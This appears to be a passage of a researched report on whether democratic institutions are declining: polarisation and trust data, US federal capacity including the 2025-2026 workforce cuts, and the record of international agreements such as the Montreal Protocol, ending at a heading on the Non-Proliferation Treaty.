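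Suppose a voter rates her own party 80, a larger rival 40 and a smaller rival 60. She rates the rivals 40 and 20 points below her own party. The larger rival has 30 percent of party supporters and the smaller has 10 percent, so the first gap gets three times the weight of the second. The voter's score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35. A country's affective polarisation is the average of such scores.

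In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points per decade, slightly faster than the gap grew, so Americans' warmth towards their own party hardly changed. Boxell and colleagues found no such common pattern in other countries.

| Country | Change per decade, whole period | Change per decade after 2000 |
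|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

Polarisation fell in six of the twelve countries over the whole period, which begins between 1967 and 1993 depending on the country. The only statistically significant changes were the falls in Sweden and Germany and the rises in the United States and Denmark. The choice of baseline matters here too, because after 2000 the trend was upward everywhere except Britain and Germany. These later rises are weak evidence of a spreading problem, because most countries had only three to seven surveys after 2000 and only the American increase was statistically significant.

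Party systems also complicate the comparison because they differ between countries and change over time. Limiting the analysis to each country's two largest parties reversed the trend in Canada and Japan.

People can dislike their rivals and still work with them. Dislike becomes a problem for self-governance when it makes defeat seem unbearable or, according to some theories of deadlock, when it makes compromise politically damaging for politicians. Neither effect should be assumed, since in Denmark affective polarisation rose while citizens' trust in parliament also rose.

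### Joining and trusting strangers

The best-known claim that citizens have changed comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), he compared the regional governments Italy set up in 1970. They had similar formal powers, but those in the north, where people had long belonged to choirs, cooperatives and clubs, performed better. He attributed this to social capital, the networks, norms and trust that help people cooperate. People who meet regularly learn whom they can rely on, and someone who cheats one neighbour soon gets a bad reputation among the others.

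In *Bowling Alone*, a 1995 essay and later a 2000 book, Putnam argued that Americans were losing this resource. Between 1980 and 1993, the number of American bowlers grew by 10 percent, while league bowling fell by 40 percent. Membership in parent-teacher associations dropped from more than 12 million in 1964 to about 7 million. The share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 58 percent in 1960 to 37 percent in 1993.

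His critics mainly objected that he had counted the decline of old organisations and missed the growth of new ones. Many parents who left the national parent-teacher association, for example, had joined local school groups outside it. The sociologist Pamela Paxton tested the wider claim in *Is Social Capital Declining in the United States?* (1999) and found that Americans had come to trust one another less, but she found no general decline in membership of associations.

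Putnam replied that many of the newer organisations ask members for money rather than time, and that people who never meet don't learn to rely on each other. This applies to groups that lobby by post, but not to a school group that meets every month. The political effects of joining groups also vary. The political scientist Sheri Berman showed that Weimar Germany was full of clubs and associations, and that the Nazis recruited through them.

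The evidence that social trust has fallen has held up better than the evidence that people join fewer organizations. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share saying that most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. But trust does not fall in every modern society. In Denmark, the share rose from under half in 1979 to almost four-fifths in 2009, according to the political scientists Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen.

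### COVID-19 as a test

Every country faced a similar ordeal within a few months during the pandemic, which offers a rare chance to compare the value of trust with that of official preparation. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021.

They first estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with world-average values for things like population density, income, altitude and the seasonality of the disease. They did the same for the share of infected people who died, adjusting for age, smoking, body weight and other risks. Then they tested whether the adjusted rates were correlated with any of 28 things that governments can influence, including expert scores for pandemic preparedness, hospital capacity, corruption, trust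 in government, and trust in other people.

The preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infections or the fatality ratio. Neither did democracy, income inequality or universal health care, according to *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), a release from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose estimates the study used. Countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. They also vaccinated more people where vaccines were widely available, as one would expect if trust works by increasing compliance.

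Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many infections higher trust would have prevented if the relationship were causal. If every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had 12.9 percent fewer infections (plausible range 5.7 to 17.8 percent). Raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level would have meant 40.3 percent fewer (24.3 to 51.4 percent), which Bollyky told the Indianapolis Business Journal would amount to 440 million infections.

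The link between trust and infections may not be causal. High-trust countries differ from low-trust ones in many ways, and a long record of competent, honest government could produce both trust and a good response to a virus. The study was exploratory and tested 28 factors, so some would appear to matter by chance. The infection counts were estimates from a model, because no country tested everyone, and most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. The data also end before the Omicron variant, which spread quickly in high-trust countries as well.

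Other researchers have defended the preparedness scores. Countries with better laboratories and death registers find more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they can look worse than countries that miss them. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues corrected for under-reporting and age and found lower death rates in countries with higher scores, although the margin of error just reached the point of no effect. Under-reporting doesn't fully explain the *Lancet* result, because that study also corrected for it.

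The date of the comparison also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, those with higher preparedness scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had vanished, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55. The virus may have reached rich, well-connected countries first, before their preparation had time to help.

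Vietnam shows how hard it is to draw a lesson about trust from a single country. In a 2022 KNAU radio interview, *One way to fight the pandemic?*, Bollyky described Vietnam as a country that did well against the virus despite a lower preparedness rating. But Vietnam is a one-party state, where people may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government, and where the police can enforce a quarantine whether or not people trust the government.

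The American case more clearly distinguishes agencies' competence from citizens' cooperation. With trust in Washington at about 20 percent, the federal government still helped companies produce vaccines within a year through Operation Warp Speed, but it had much less success persuading people to take them. The *Lancet* study compared different countries during a single period, so none of this evidence shows what happens as trust falls within a country.

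### Imagined decline and healthy distrust

People are poor judges of whether others have become worse, as the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert showed in *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023). People in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and surveys have recorded this belief for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality barely changed over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert explain this by arguing that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, while their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the past seems more moral than the present. Consistent with this explanation, the illusion shrank or disappeared when participants were asked about friends and family, or about times before they were born.

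Evidence on behaviour supports the same conclusion. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined 511 studies from 1956 to 2017 in which Americans played games that pit private gain against a common benefit. Cooperation rose slightly over that period. Many of the players were students in laboratories with little money at stake, so the result is better evidence of people's willingness to cooperate than of whether they would pay a new tax.

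These findings are a good reason to ignore polls in which people say that citizens used to be more public-spirited, but they don't explain the fall in political trust. Pew asked each generation about the government of its day, so faulty memories of the past can't have produced the trend. The fall in social trust is harder to reconcile with Mastroianni and Gilbert's results, because it also comes from questions about the present. Americans may have become warier of strangers without strangers behaving any worse.

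A real fall in trust may still be harmless, or even useful. *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, by Stoker, Jennings and Norris, questions the usual assumption that less trust is always bad. Citizens who trust a corrupt or incompetent government will comply with bad policies and re-elect the people responsible. The OECD likewise regards "skeptical trust", in which people trust courts and police more than politicians, as normal in a democracy.

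This argument works only if distrust follows performance, which it does imperfectly. In the OECD survey, only 28 percent of people who named corruption as one of their country's main problems trusted the national government, which fits the idea of a watchful public. The OECD (2026) also found a 47-point gap in trust between people who feel they have a say in politics and those who don't. This fits the same idea, although people who already trust the government may be more inclined to believe they have a say.

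Greece fits this pattern less well. Trust in its government fell from over 50 percent in 2004 to 7 percent in 2012, during a depression that shrank the economy by a quarter. Unemployment has since fallen steeply and the administration has modernised, but the OECD reports that trust has been slow to recover. The Americans whose trust changed within three weeks of an inauguration weren't responding to performance.

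Even well-founded distrust has a drawback. It may lead voters to remove a bad government, but it carries over to the next one, which may need people to accept a vaccine or a tax before it has had time to earn their confidence.

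## What has happened to the capacity of the United States government?

A weaker federal government would matter well beyond the United States, because many of the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) are based there. Most writing on institutional decline is also about America, so its record is the best documented, but the trends in trust and polarisation suggest it isn't typical of other democracies.

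### A long decline or something else

Sitaraman argues that American state capacity has been in "secular" decline since about 1970, using the economists' term for a long-term trend rather than a temporary shock or a cycle. He bases this argument on fifteen "dynamics" that he thinks reduce capacity. Four are general principles, and eleven are features of American politics, law and society.

Government capacity is easier to destroy than to build. A president can dismiss experienced officials in weeks, but a successor may need years to recruit and train replacements. Suppose one party's presidents reduce an agency's capacity by 20 percent each time they govern, and the other party's presidents raise it by 10 percent. An agency that starts at 100 will be at 88 after each party has governed once and about 77 after each has governed twice. Losses can also spread to other services. A cut to the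 postal service, for example, may delay benefit cheques and passport renewals.

Sitaraman blames supporters of government as well as its opponents. Presidents of both parties have promised to shrink the bureaucracy, and Democrats have favoured complicated programmes that few voters notice and that companies can fight in court. After the 2008 financial crash, the Dodd-Frank Act set up a council that could place risky financial firms other than banks under closer supervision. Sitaraman writes that fifteen years later, no such firms were under that supervision. Courts have also become less willing to accept agencies' readings of the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned Chevron deference, its rule that judges should generally accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

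Sitaraman thinks the list of downward pressures on government capacity is long enough to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who denies a long decline. But the list can't show that capacity has fallen, or by how much, unless someone weighs those pressures against improvements such as better technology.

He also describes three rival readings of recent American history. In one, Donald Trump is an exception. Joe Biden predicted in 2019 that Americans would remember Trump's presidency as an aberration. On this view, the country had a working administration, one president broke with its traditions, and a later one can restore them. The speed of the cuts in 2025 supports this reading, but Trump's return to office makes it harder to see him as an aberration.

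Others see a partisan cycle in which Republican presidents weaken agencies and Democratic presidents rebuild them. Legal scholars have documented how Nixon, Reagan and Trump weakened agencies. If Democrats fully repair the damage each time, capacity has no long-term trend, and anyone who measures it during a Republican presidency will mistake a low point for a decline.

Many conservatives and libertarians think an overgrown government is returning to its proper size. They argue that agencies have taken over powers that belong to Congress, the courts or the states, and that unelected officials use these powers with too little accountability. A government with fewer tasks might also do each of them better. The legal scholar Aaron Nielson argued in 2021 that the reforms realistically on offer shouldn't enfeeble the federal government and might make its policies fairer. The case for a smaller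 government is partly a view about what government ought to do, which no measure of capacity can settle. It also implies that the government will perform its remaining tasks at least as well as before, and evidence can test that prediction.

Edward Knudsen, one of the researchers behind the Berggruen Governance Index, reached a conclusion close to Sitaraman's in *A falling star?* (2023). He found that American state capacity and democratic accountability had both declined under successive administrations. The article predates Trump's re-election, so its findings don't reflect the cuts of 2025. In an interview with Gultasli, *Populist Actors Boost State Capacity for Some, While Undermining It Overall*, Knudsen traced much of the decline to decades of underinvestment. He argued that poor services frustrate voters, who turn to populists offering simple answers, and that these leaders then tend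 to weaken the state further.

### Staff, population and spending

Until 2025, the federal workforce shrank relative to the population but not in absolute terms. Sitaraman points out that civilian agencies employ barely more people than they did under Eisenhower in the 1950s, while the population has more than doubled. In February 2026 the federal government had 2,683,000 civilian employees, including postal workers, according to official figures reported by The Washington Times (2026). That was the smallest number since 1966 and close to the 2.7 million it employed at the end of the 1950s, but it now has roughly half as many employees per resident as it did then. Federal spending, adjusted for inflation, is about five times what it was in the mid-1960s.

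These ratios probably overstate how much harder each official's job has become. Much of the extra spending goes to pensions and health insurance, and computers let one clerk handle far more payments than in 1966. Contractors also do work that officials once did, although Sitaraman argues that outsourcing has sometimes raised costs and weakened agencies' expertise.

Recent changes in the size of the federal workforce don't follow the president's party. Federal employment rose by 4 percent during Trump's first term and by 6 percent under Biden, from 2.09 million in December 2016 to 2.31 million in December 2024, according to figures compiled by the Pew Research Center, which exclude postal workers. Bill Clinton's administration, also Democratic, had earlier pursued a programme of job cuts and outsourcing.

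A steady total can also hide large shifts between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national hospital system for veterans, has gained 131,847 employees since fiscal year 2015, according to the federal Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes* data page. The Treasury, which includes the tax service, has lost 21,296. The Social Security Administration and the departments of Agriculture and Health have also shrunk. Whether people think the government has grown or shrunk may therefore reasonably depend on which agencies they deal with.

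### What Congress still passes

Congress has also reduced its own capacity. After Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994, they cut its committee staff by about a third. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts had advised members on scientific and technical questions.

Congress also passes fewer laws. The Congress of 2003 and 2004 enacted 504, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 enacted 274, which Legis1 calls the lowest total in modern American history. The current Congress may enact even fewer. The National Archives lists 72 laws for its first session in *119th Congress* and another 77 by 23 November 2026 in *Public Laws*. Congress often passes many bills in its final weeks, but this one would need 125 more to match its predecessor.

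Counting laws exaggerates the decline, because Congress increasingly bundles many bills into one. The Fulcrum, an American news site, calculated that 196 bills became law in 2025, including those folded into larger laws, compared with 61 by the usual count. The laws Trump signed that year filled 1,976 pages, more than Ronald Reagan or George W. Bush had signed by the same point, but far fewer than the 3,478 pages under Barack Obama.

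The contents of the laws matter more than their number or length. Of the 77 laws that the National Archives lists for 2026, 54 are one or two pages long, and many transfer a parcel of land or extend an existing programme. Four laws that fund the government account for 71 percent of the pages. The main exception is a 139-page housing act, which shows that Congress can still pass a long law on a domestic problem.

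Congress finds it especially hard to create new regulation. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but the rules for them largely exclude new regulations and institutional reforms. So the parties have pursued their main plans through taxes and spending. By a count Sitaraman cites, Congress has passed only one significant pollution-control law since 1990, a 2016 reform of chemical safety rules.

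Presidents have filled part of the gap by acting alone, but their successors can easily undo what they did. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Companies and other countries have little reason to plan around a policy that may last only four years.

Both chambers of Congress also spend less of their time on lawmaking. A *Washington Post* column quoted by the Dreier Roundtable, a programme at Claremont McKenna College, reports that the House held 362 votes in 2025, barely half as many as in 2017. The Senate held 659, but almost 60 percent of them advanced the president's nominees.

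### The cost of a mile of highway

The Interstate Highway System, like the two Paris railways that Crozier compared, shows how governments handled much the same task at different times. States built it over several decades, and a mile of highway is a fairly constant product. *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2023) compares each state's annual spending with the miles it opened. Inflation-adjusted spending per mile more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, a mile in the early 1990s cost over four times as much as one in the late 1950s.

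The increase remained after Brooks and Liscow accounted for geographic conditions that existed before construction and affect its cost. They checked this because states might have built the easy rural stretches first and left the mountains and cities until last. Wages and material prices also explained little of the increase.

Brooks and Liscow tested two other explanations. Richer people may demand better roads, and higher house prices make a route through a town more expensive. Changes in income and housing prices statistically accounted for about half of the increase. An earlier version of the study (Brooks and Liscow 2019) reported that they explained nearly all of it, so the share depends on the method. The study also found suggestive evidence that the rise of "citizen voice" contributed to the increase. In the early 1970s, new laws and court decisions gave residents more ways to challenge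 a project. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but many other things changed in those years.

The higher spending was not necessarily waste, since some of it may have paid for noise barriers or for routes that spared neighbourhoods earlier planners would have demolished. The study also ends in the early 1990s, and it concerns the states at least as much as the federal government, because states built the roads with mostly federal money. It is still unusually good evidence that American governments came to pay much more for a similar result.

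Environmental reviews also seem to have become slower. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1981 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality advised that a full review should take only about a year, even for a large, complex energy project. The council later found that reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that the median was three and a half. The 1981 figure was an expectation rather than a measurement, so the true slowdown may be smaller. In 2023 Congress set a general two-year limit for full reviews, which shows that it can still notice this kind of problem and try to correct it.

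The evidence on federal regulations is weaker. Many legal scholars believe that agencies now take much longer to write rules because they must give long explanations and survive legal challenges. But Sitaraman acknowledges that a study by Jason and Susan Yackee of rule-making from 1950 to 1990 found only mixed and relatively weak evidence of a serious slowdown.

### Counting breakdowns

Paul Light, a scholar of public administration at New York University, tried to measure the government's performance by counting its visible breakdowns. He defined a breakdown as a failure to carry out the laws faithfully because of some bureaucratic fault. To find them, he searched the Pew Research Center's News Interest Index, which tracks how closely the public follows news stories. Government Executive's *Government's Biggest Failures, 2001-2014* (2014) describes his first list of 41 breakdowns. The Fiscal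 Times reports that he counted an average of 1.6 breakdowns a year from 1986 to 2001 and 3.0 a year afterwards. Light's *Vision + Action = Faithful Execution* (2016) extended the list to 48.

Chance probably doesn't explain a near doubling over such long periods, but Light's method could explain much of it. His list depends on what the public noticed, so a change in news coverage could raise the count even if agencies performed as well as before. The list also omits failures that nobody reported and disasters that agencies quietly prevented. His series begins in 1986, which leaves out Vietnam, Watergate and most of the period that Sitaraman takes as the start of the decline.

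The list also mixes very different events, including the slow response to Hurricane Katrina, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, and a leak by presidential advisers that exposed a CIA officer. The Katrina response is plausible evidence of weak capacity, but Enron was a private fraud that regulators failed to stop, and the leak was deliberate misconduct. Light also doesn't measure how many tasks the government attempted, and a government that attempts more would have more breakdowns even if its failure rate stayed the same.

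Critics on the right object that Light missed a deeper kind of failure. Muhlhausen (2014), in *New Brookings Report on Government Failures Ignores Failed Social Programs*, complained that Light left out social programmes that don't work. The failures Light did list didn't surprise Muhlhausen, who thought the government had expanded far beyond its core functions. *Paul Light on Government Failure* (2014), from the libertarian website Downsizing Government, argued that many of the policies were bound to cause problems however well officials carried them out. Light wants lawmakers to plan for staffing and administration when they design a policy, while these critics want the government to attempt less. Light's count of failures is consistent with both views, because an underfunded state and an overextended one would both fail often.

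### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The federal workforce shrank faster in 2025 than in any year for decades. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, covers 22 large agencies. Nearly 378,000 employees left them in 2025 and about 127,000 joined. From December 2024 to January 2026, their combined workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent.

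Eighteen of the 22 agencies lost more than 10 percent of their staff, but the cuts were very uneven. The Department of Education lost over 45 percent, while the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost about 1 percent. Sitaraman expects this pattern to leave the country with weak social and regulatory agencies and a strong security state. The totals also don't show what happened to small specialist teams, including those that evaluate AI systems, where a few departures can matter a great deal.

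OPM data through September 2026 show a net loss of 258,108 employees since Trump's inauguration, although some figures from the Department of War (formerly Defense) are incomplete. Most of this reduction seems to have happened by the start of 2026. More than 141,000 people took the Deferred Resignation Program, which let them stop working and collect full pay for several months before they left.

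The GAO figures exclude the US Agency for International Development, which didn't supply data. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83 percent of the agency's programmes and would move the rest to the State Department. The administration also tried to close the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crash to protect borrowers.

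The administration presented the cuts as a correction. In February 2025 the White House announced that it was reining in "government overreach" and starting to dismantle what it considered an unconstitutional administrative state. OPM describes the departures as the result of "workforce reshaping" and attributes shifts between agencies to changing priorities and missions. There is a democratic argument for the cuts. Voters elected a president who had attacked the bureaucracy for years, and he can hardly change its direction without changing its staff. Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce* reports that most of those who left chose to.

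"Voluntarily" needs qualification. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, had said he wanted civil servants to be "traumatically affected" so that they wouldn't want to go to work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cuts, attributes many of the departures to pressure campaigns. It also points out that Congress still supports many of the programmes those staff ran, and that the administration generally had no clear plan for maintaining them. This weakens the argument that the government is shrinking to a proper size. If the law still requires the same work, removing the people who do it widens the capacity gap unless the remaining staff become more productive.

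There is little evidence so far on how the cuts have affected services, partly because about 65 percent of 2025's departures came in the second half of the year. In March 2025 the government still had 10,742 more civilian employees than a year earlier, according to Federal News Network's *How the Trump administration's workforce cuts stack up against federal employment history* (2025). Performance figures for 2025 therefore mostly describe agencies that still had much of their staff. A backlog or a missed inspection may also take years to cause visible harm.

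The effect on foreign aid was more immediate, because ending a programme stops whatever it delivered. But ending programmes was a choice about what the government should do, and it is weak evidence of how well the government can do what it still attempts. Sitaraman worries more about the cancelled contracts and grants in aid, university research and other fields. A government that breaks its agreements will find fewer partners for long projects, even under a president who wants to start them.

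The fall in recruitment may cause the longest-lasting damage. Pew reports that new hires fell from 263,433 in 2024 to 116,912 in 2025. The government was already short of young staff, who would normally replace those who retire. By January 2026 only 7.9 percent of federal employees were under 30, compared with 19.4 percent of the whole labour force, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*.

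The cuts to the federal workforce look drastic or modest depending on the baseline. Pew found that the workforce was 10 percent smaller in December 2025 than a year earlier, but only 0.3 percent smaller than in December 2017, when few people thought the government had collapsed. The comparison with 2017 is only partly reassuring, because an experienced engineer and a new recruit each count as one employee, and because the agencies that lost the most staff in 2025 were not the ones that had grown the most before then.

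### What the government still does well

Some federal work has improved greatly, even by the strict test of comparing performance on the same task over time. The National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of a storm's position have much smaller errors than they did in the 1970s. Satellites and computers account for much of this improvement, but an agency has to buy them and know how to use them. Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine programme, also suggests that federal agencies could still organise a difficult technical project in 2020.

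Light also studied the government's successes by asking 450 historians and political scientists to rate 50 of its major efforts since 1945 on importance, difficulty and success. They ranked the rebuilding of Europe after the Second World War first and the expansion of the right to vote second. By 2016 Light thought that 23 of the top 25 achievements were under threat, but he also listed gains, including wider health insurance, prescription-drug coverage for older people, and cleaner air and water. Such a survey favours older programmes, because experts can only call a policy a success after it has had time to work.

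The government can also repair its mistakes quickly. HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance under Obama's reform, barely worked when it opened in October 2013, and Light rightly includes it in his list of breakdowns. But a repair team had it working for most users within about two months.

Sitaraman offers counterexamples to his own thesis. Early data suggested that the Biden administration's subsidies for domestic production were succeeding, although critics had thought their many conditions would slow construction. The Internal Revenue Service also built Direct File, which let people file their tax returns for free, and its users liked it. Direct File shows that agencies could build a good public service, but its quality did not stop the Trump administration from moving to end it.

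### Absolute and relative decline in the American record

The case for absolute decline is strongest for the government's ability to pass major regulatory laws and build public works. Congress now rarely creates new regulatory programmes of the kind it created around 1970, and the cost of building a mile of highway rose several-fold. The highway figures are more reliable than the counts of laws, but older. Americans gained protections in return, since residents can now resist a destructive road and a Senate minority can stop a bad bill. Someone who values these protections may think they justify the decline, but the institutions are still less able to act.

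The evidence up to 2024 on the everyday work of federal agencies fits relative decline better than absolute decline. Staff numbers were stable or rising and some services improved, but the population, the economy and the range of things to regulate grew. Sitaraman notes that technology platforms became a major industry without a dedicated regulator. This is a clearer sign of a capacity gap than the ratio of officials to residents, because more productive clerical work can make up for having fewer officials per resident but not for the lack of a regulator.

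Since 2025 the federal government has lost staff in absolute terms, and in foreign aid it has lost services too. It is too early to say whether agencies outside foreign aid can do less than before. Knudsen found a decline under earlier presidents, which is evidence against Trump being the sole cause, but the size of the 2025 cuts makes it hard to see them as just the continuation of a slow trend. They could turn a mostly relative decline in administration into an absolute one, especially if Sitaraman is right that a later government would need years to replace the lost expertise.

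## Are states losing the ability to make and keep agreements with one another?

Governments still reach major agreements, but new treaties became rarer after 2000, and the largest powers are less willing to accept limits on themselves, most clearly in nuclear arms control. It is harder to say whether states have become less able to make and keep agreements, because their relations and the problems they negotiate over have also changed.

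### Why dangerous technologies often need agreements

A national regulator can deal with many dangers alone, such as unsafe bridges, which mostly harm people in the country that built them. But a factory that releases ozone-destroying gas damages the ozone layer above every country, and one state's missiles mainly threaten other states. A state that restrains itself in such cases bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit, and a rival may exploit its restraint.

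Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon. A state that builds it gains 3 and makes the other lose 5. If both build, each ends at −2, and if neither does, each stays at 0. But each state is better off by 3 if it builds, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both build. A promise without enforcement doesn't help, because a state that breaks it still gains 3. If a state caught cheating loses 10, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 30 percent.

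An agreement like this needs a shared aim, such as keeping the number of nuclear states small, and verification, so that each party can tell whether the others comply. It also needs enforcement, which among states usually means that a state that cheats loses trade or aid, or that the other parties resume what they gave up. It needs a way to adjust the rules as science and technology change. Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, suggests that environmental damage is worsening despite a large body of treaties partly because many of those treaties can't adapt.

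### The gridlock thesis

In *Gridlock* (2013), the political scientists Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argued that cooperation between governments had stalled just as the world needed more of it, so the decline they described was relative to need. They gave four causes: a larger number of influential countries in negotiations, harder problems, institutional inertia and fragmentation.

Trade illustrates how agreement gets harder as the number of powers grows. Twenty-three countries signed the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members, so the number of pairs of countries that might disagree has grown from 253 to 13,695. Countries negotiate in blocs, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but the newer members include China, which negotiators cannot ignore. The trade talks that began in Doha in 2001 never reached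 the planned overall agreement.

Problems also get harder when an agreement has to change how people live and work at home. A tariff is a tax that a government can cut at the border, but a climate agreement affects power stations, farms and cars. Inertia means that institutions keep rules that suited an earlier world. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each with a veto, still hold the seats the founders assigned in 1945. Fragmentation means that many bodies have overlapping responsibilities, so a government can choose the one that suits it, or each body can wait for another to act.

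An article also titled *Gridlock* adds that these obstacles result partly from earlier success. For instance, open trade helped poor countries grow rich, which created new powers with their own demands.

The argument that international negotiations are gridlocked rests mainly on case histories, which can show how talks stall but not how often they do. An openDemocracy essay lists nuclear proliferation, small arms, financial instability, biodiversity and climate change among the stalled fields. But earlier negotiations could also be slow. Governments spent nine years negotiating the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which entered into force twelve years later.

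A co-author of the book later wrote in an essay for Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme that the problem had probably worsened. He described a loop in which unsolved global problems help nationalists win elections, and nationalist leaders then reject the cooperation that might solve them. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Gridlock*, a summary of the book, is more hopeful about cities, companies and campaign groups, which have filled part of the gap left by states with their own cross-border arrangements.

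### Fewer treaties and more informal arrangements

*When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) contains the best-known count of treaties. It covers new multilateral treaties (those among many states) deposited with the UN Secretary-General. The total was between 34 and 37 in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, then fell to 20 in the 2000s. A broader UN database shows a similar fall, from 406 multilateral treaties in the 1990s to 262 in the 2000s, and treaties between two states fell by about a quarter.

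Pauwelyn and colleagues also reported that governments deposited no new multilateral treaties from 2011 to 2013. That can't be true of all of 2013, because governments adopted the Arms Trade Treaty and the Minamata Convention on mercury that year. They have since concluded the Paris climate agreement, a treaty banning nuclear weapons and a convention on cybercrime, so treaty-making slowed but did not stop.

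Fewer new treaties don't necessarily mean less cooperation. Israel (2014) argued in *Treaty Stasis* that a field may need few new treaties because the existing ones work. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, new treaties fell by almost half, while amendments, protocols and other additions to existing treaties fell by about a fifth. This difference offers some support for Israel's explanation, since additions would fall less if states had moved from making new agreements to maintaining existing ones. But the explanation doesn't account for why additions fell at all.

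Pauwelyn and colleagues accept that such saturation explains part of the slowdown, but they also found a turn to informal agreements. They count cooperation as informal if it takes place outside traditional international organisations, involves regulators rather than diplomats, or doesn't produce a binding treaty. Examples include the G20, the Financial Stability Board and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty on tobacco in 2003 but non-binding strategies on diet in 2004 and alcohol in 2010. Governments have also dealt with AI mostly through summits and dialogues.

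No office keeps a list of informal agreements, so their growth is harder to measure than the fall in treaties. Pauwelyn and colleagues drew on 30 case studies and noted that the number of standards from the International Organization for Standardization had risen from under 10,000 in 2000 to more than 19,000. Many of these standards, however, are technical norms that no government negotiated.

Informal agreements work well when everyone gains by following the same rule, such as a standard format for shipping documents. They are weaker when a state can gain by cheating. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, each member decides for itself whether to allow an export, so a state that wants to sell a dangerous machine can do so legally.

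### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a successful agreement on a dangerous technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole the same year, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

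Several conditions made this possible. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans, so American companies preferred a worldwide limit to a national one that spared their competitors. Poor countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change.

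The protocol also made staying out costly, because members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer countries to trade CFCs with. Every UN member state eventually ratified it.

Verification relied on national reports and on atmospheric measurements that no government could falsify. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. The parties can also tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled without each country ratifying the change. They used this rule to turn the original 50% cut into a complete phase-out.

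Countries have stopped making and using about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. In 2016 the parties also agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that warm the climate, and most countries have since ratified that amendment. So states can still make such agreements under similar conditions.

Climate change as a whole meets few of those conditions. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users than CFCs had, and replacing them costs much more. allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Global Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that almost 200 countries failed to reach an overall deal at the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, even after two extra days. More than 90 of them backed a separate initiative on electrification, another example of cooperation moving outside the formal text.

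### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked

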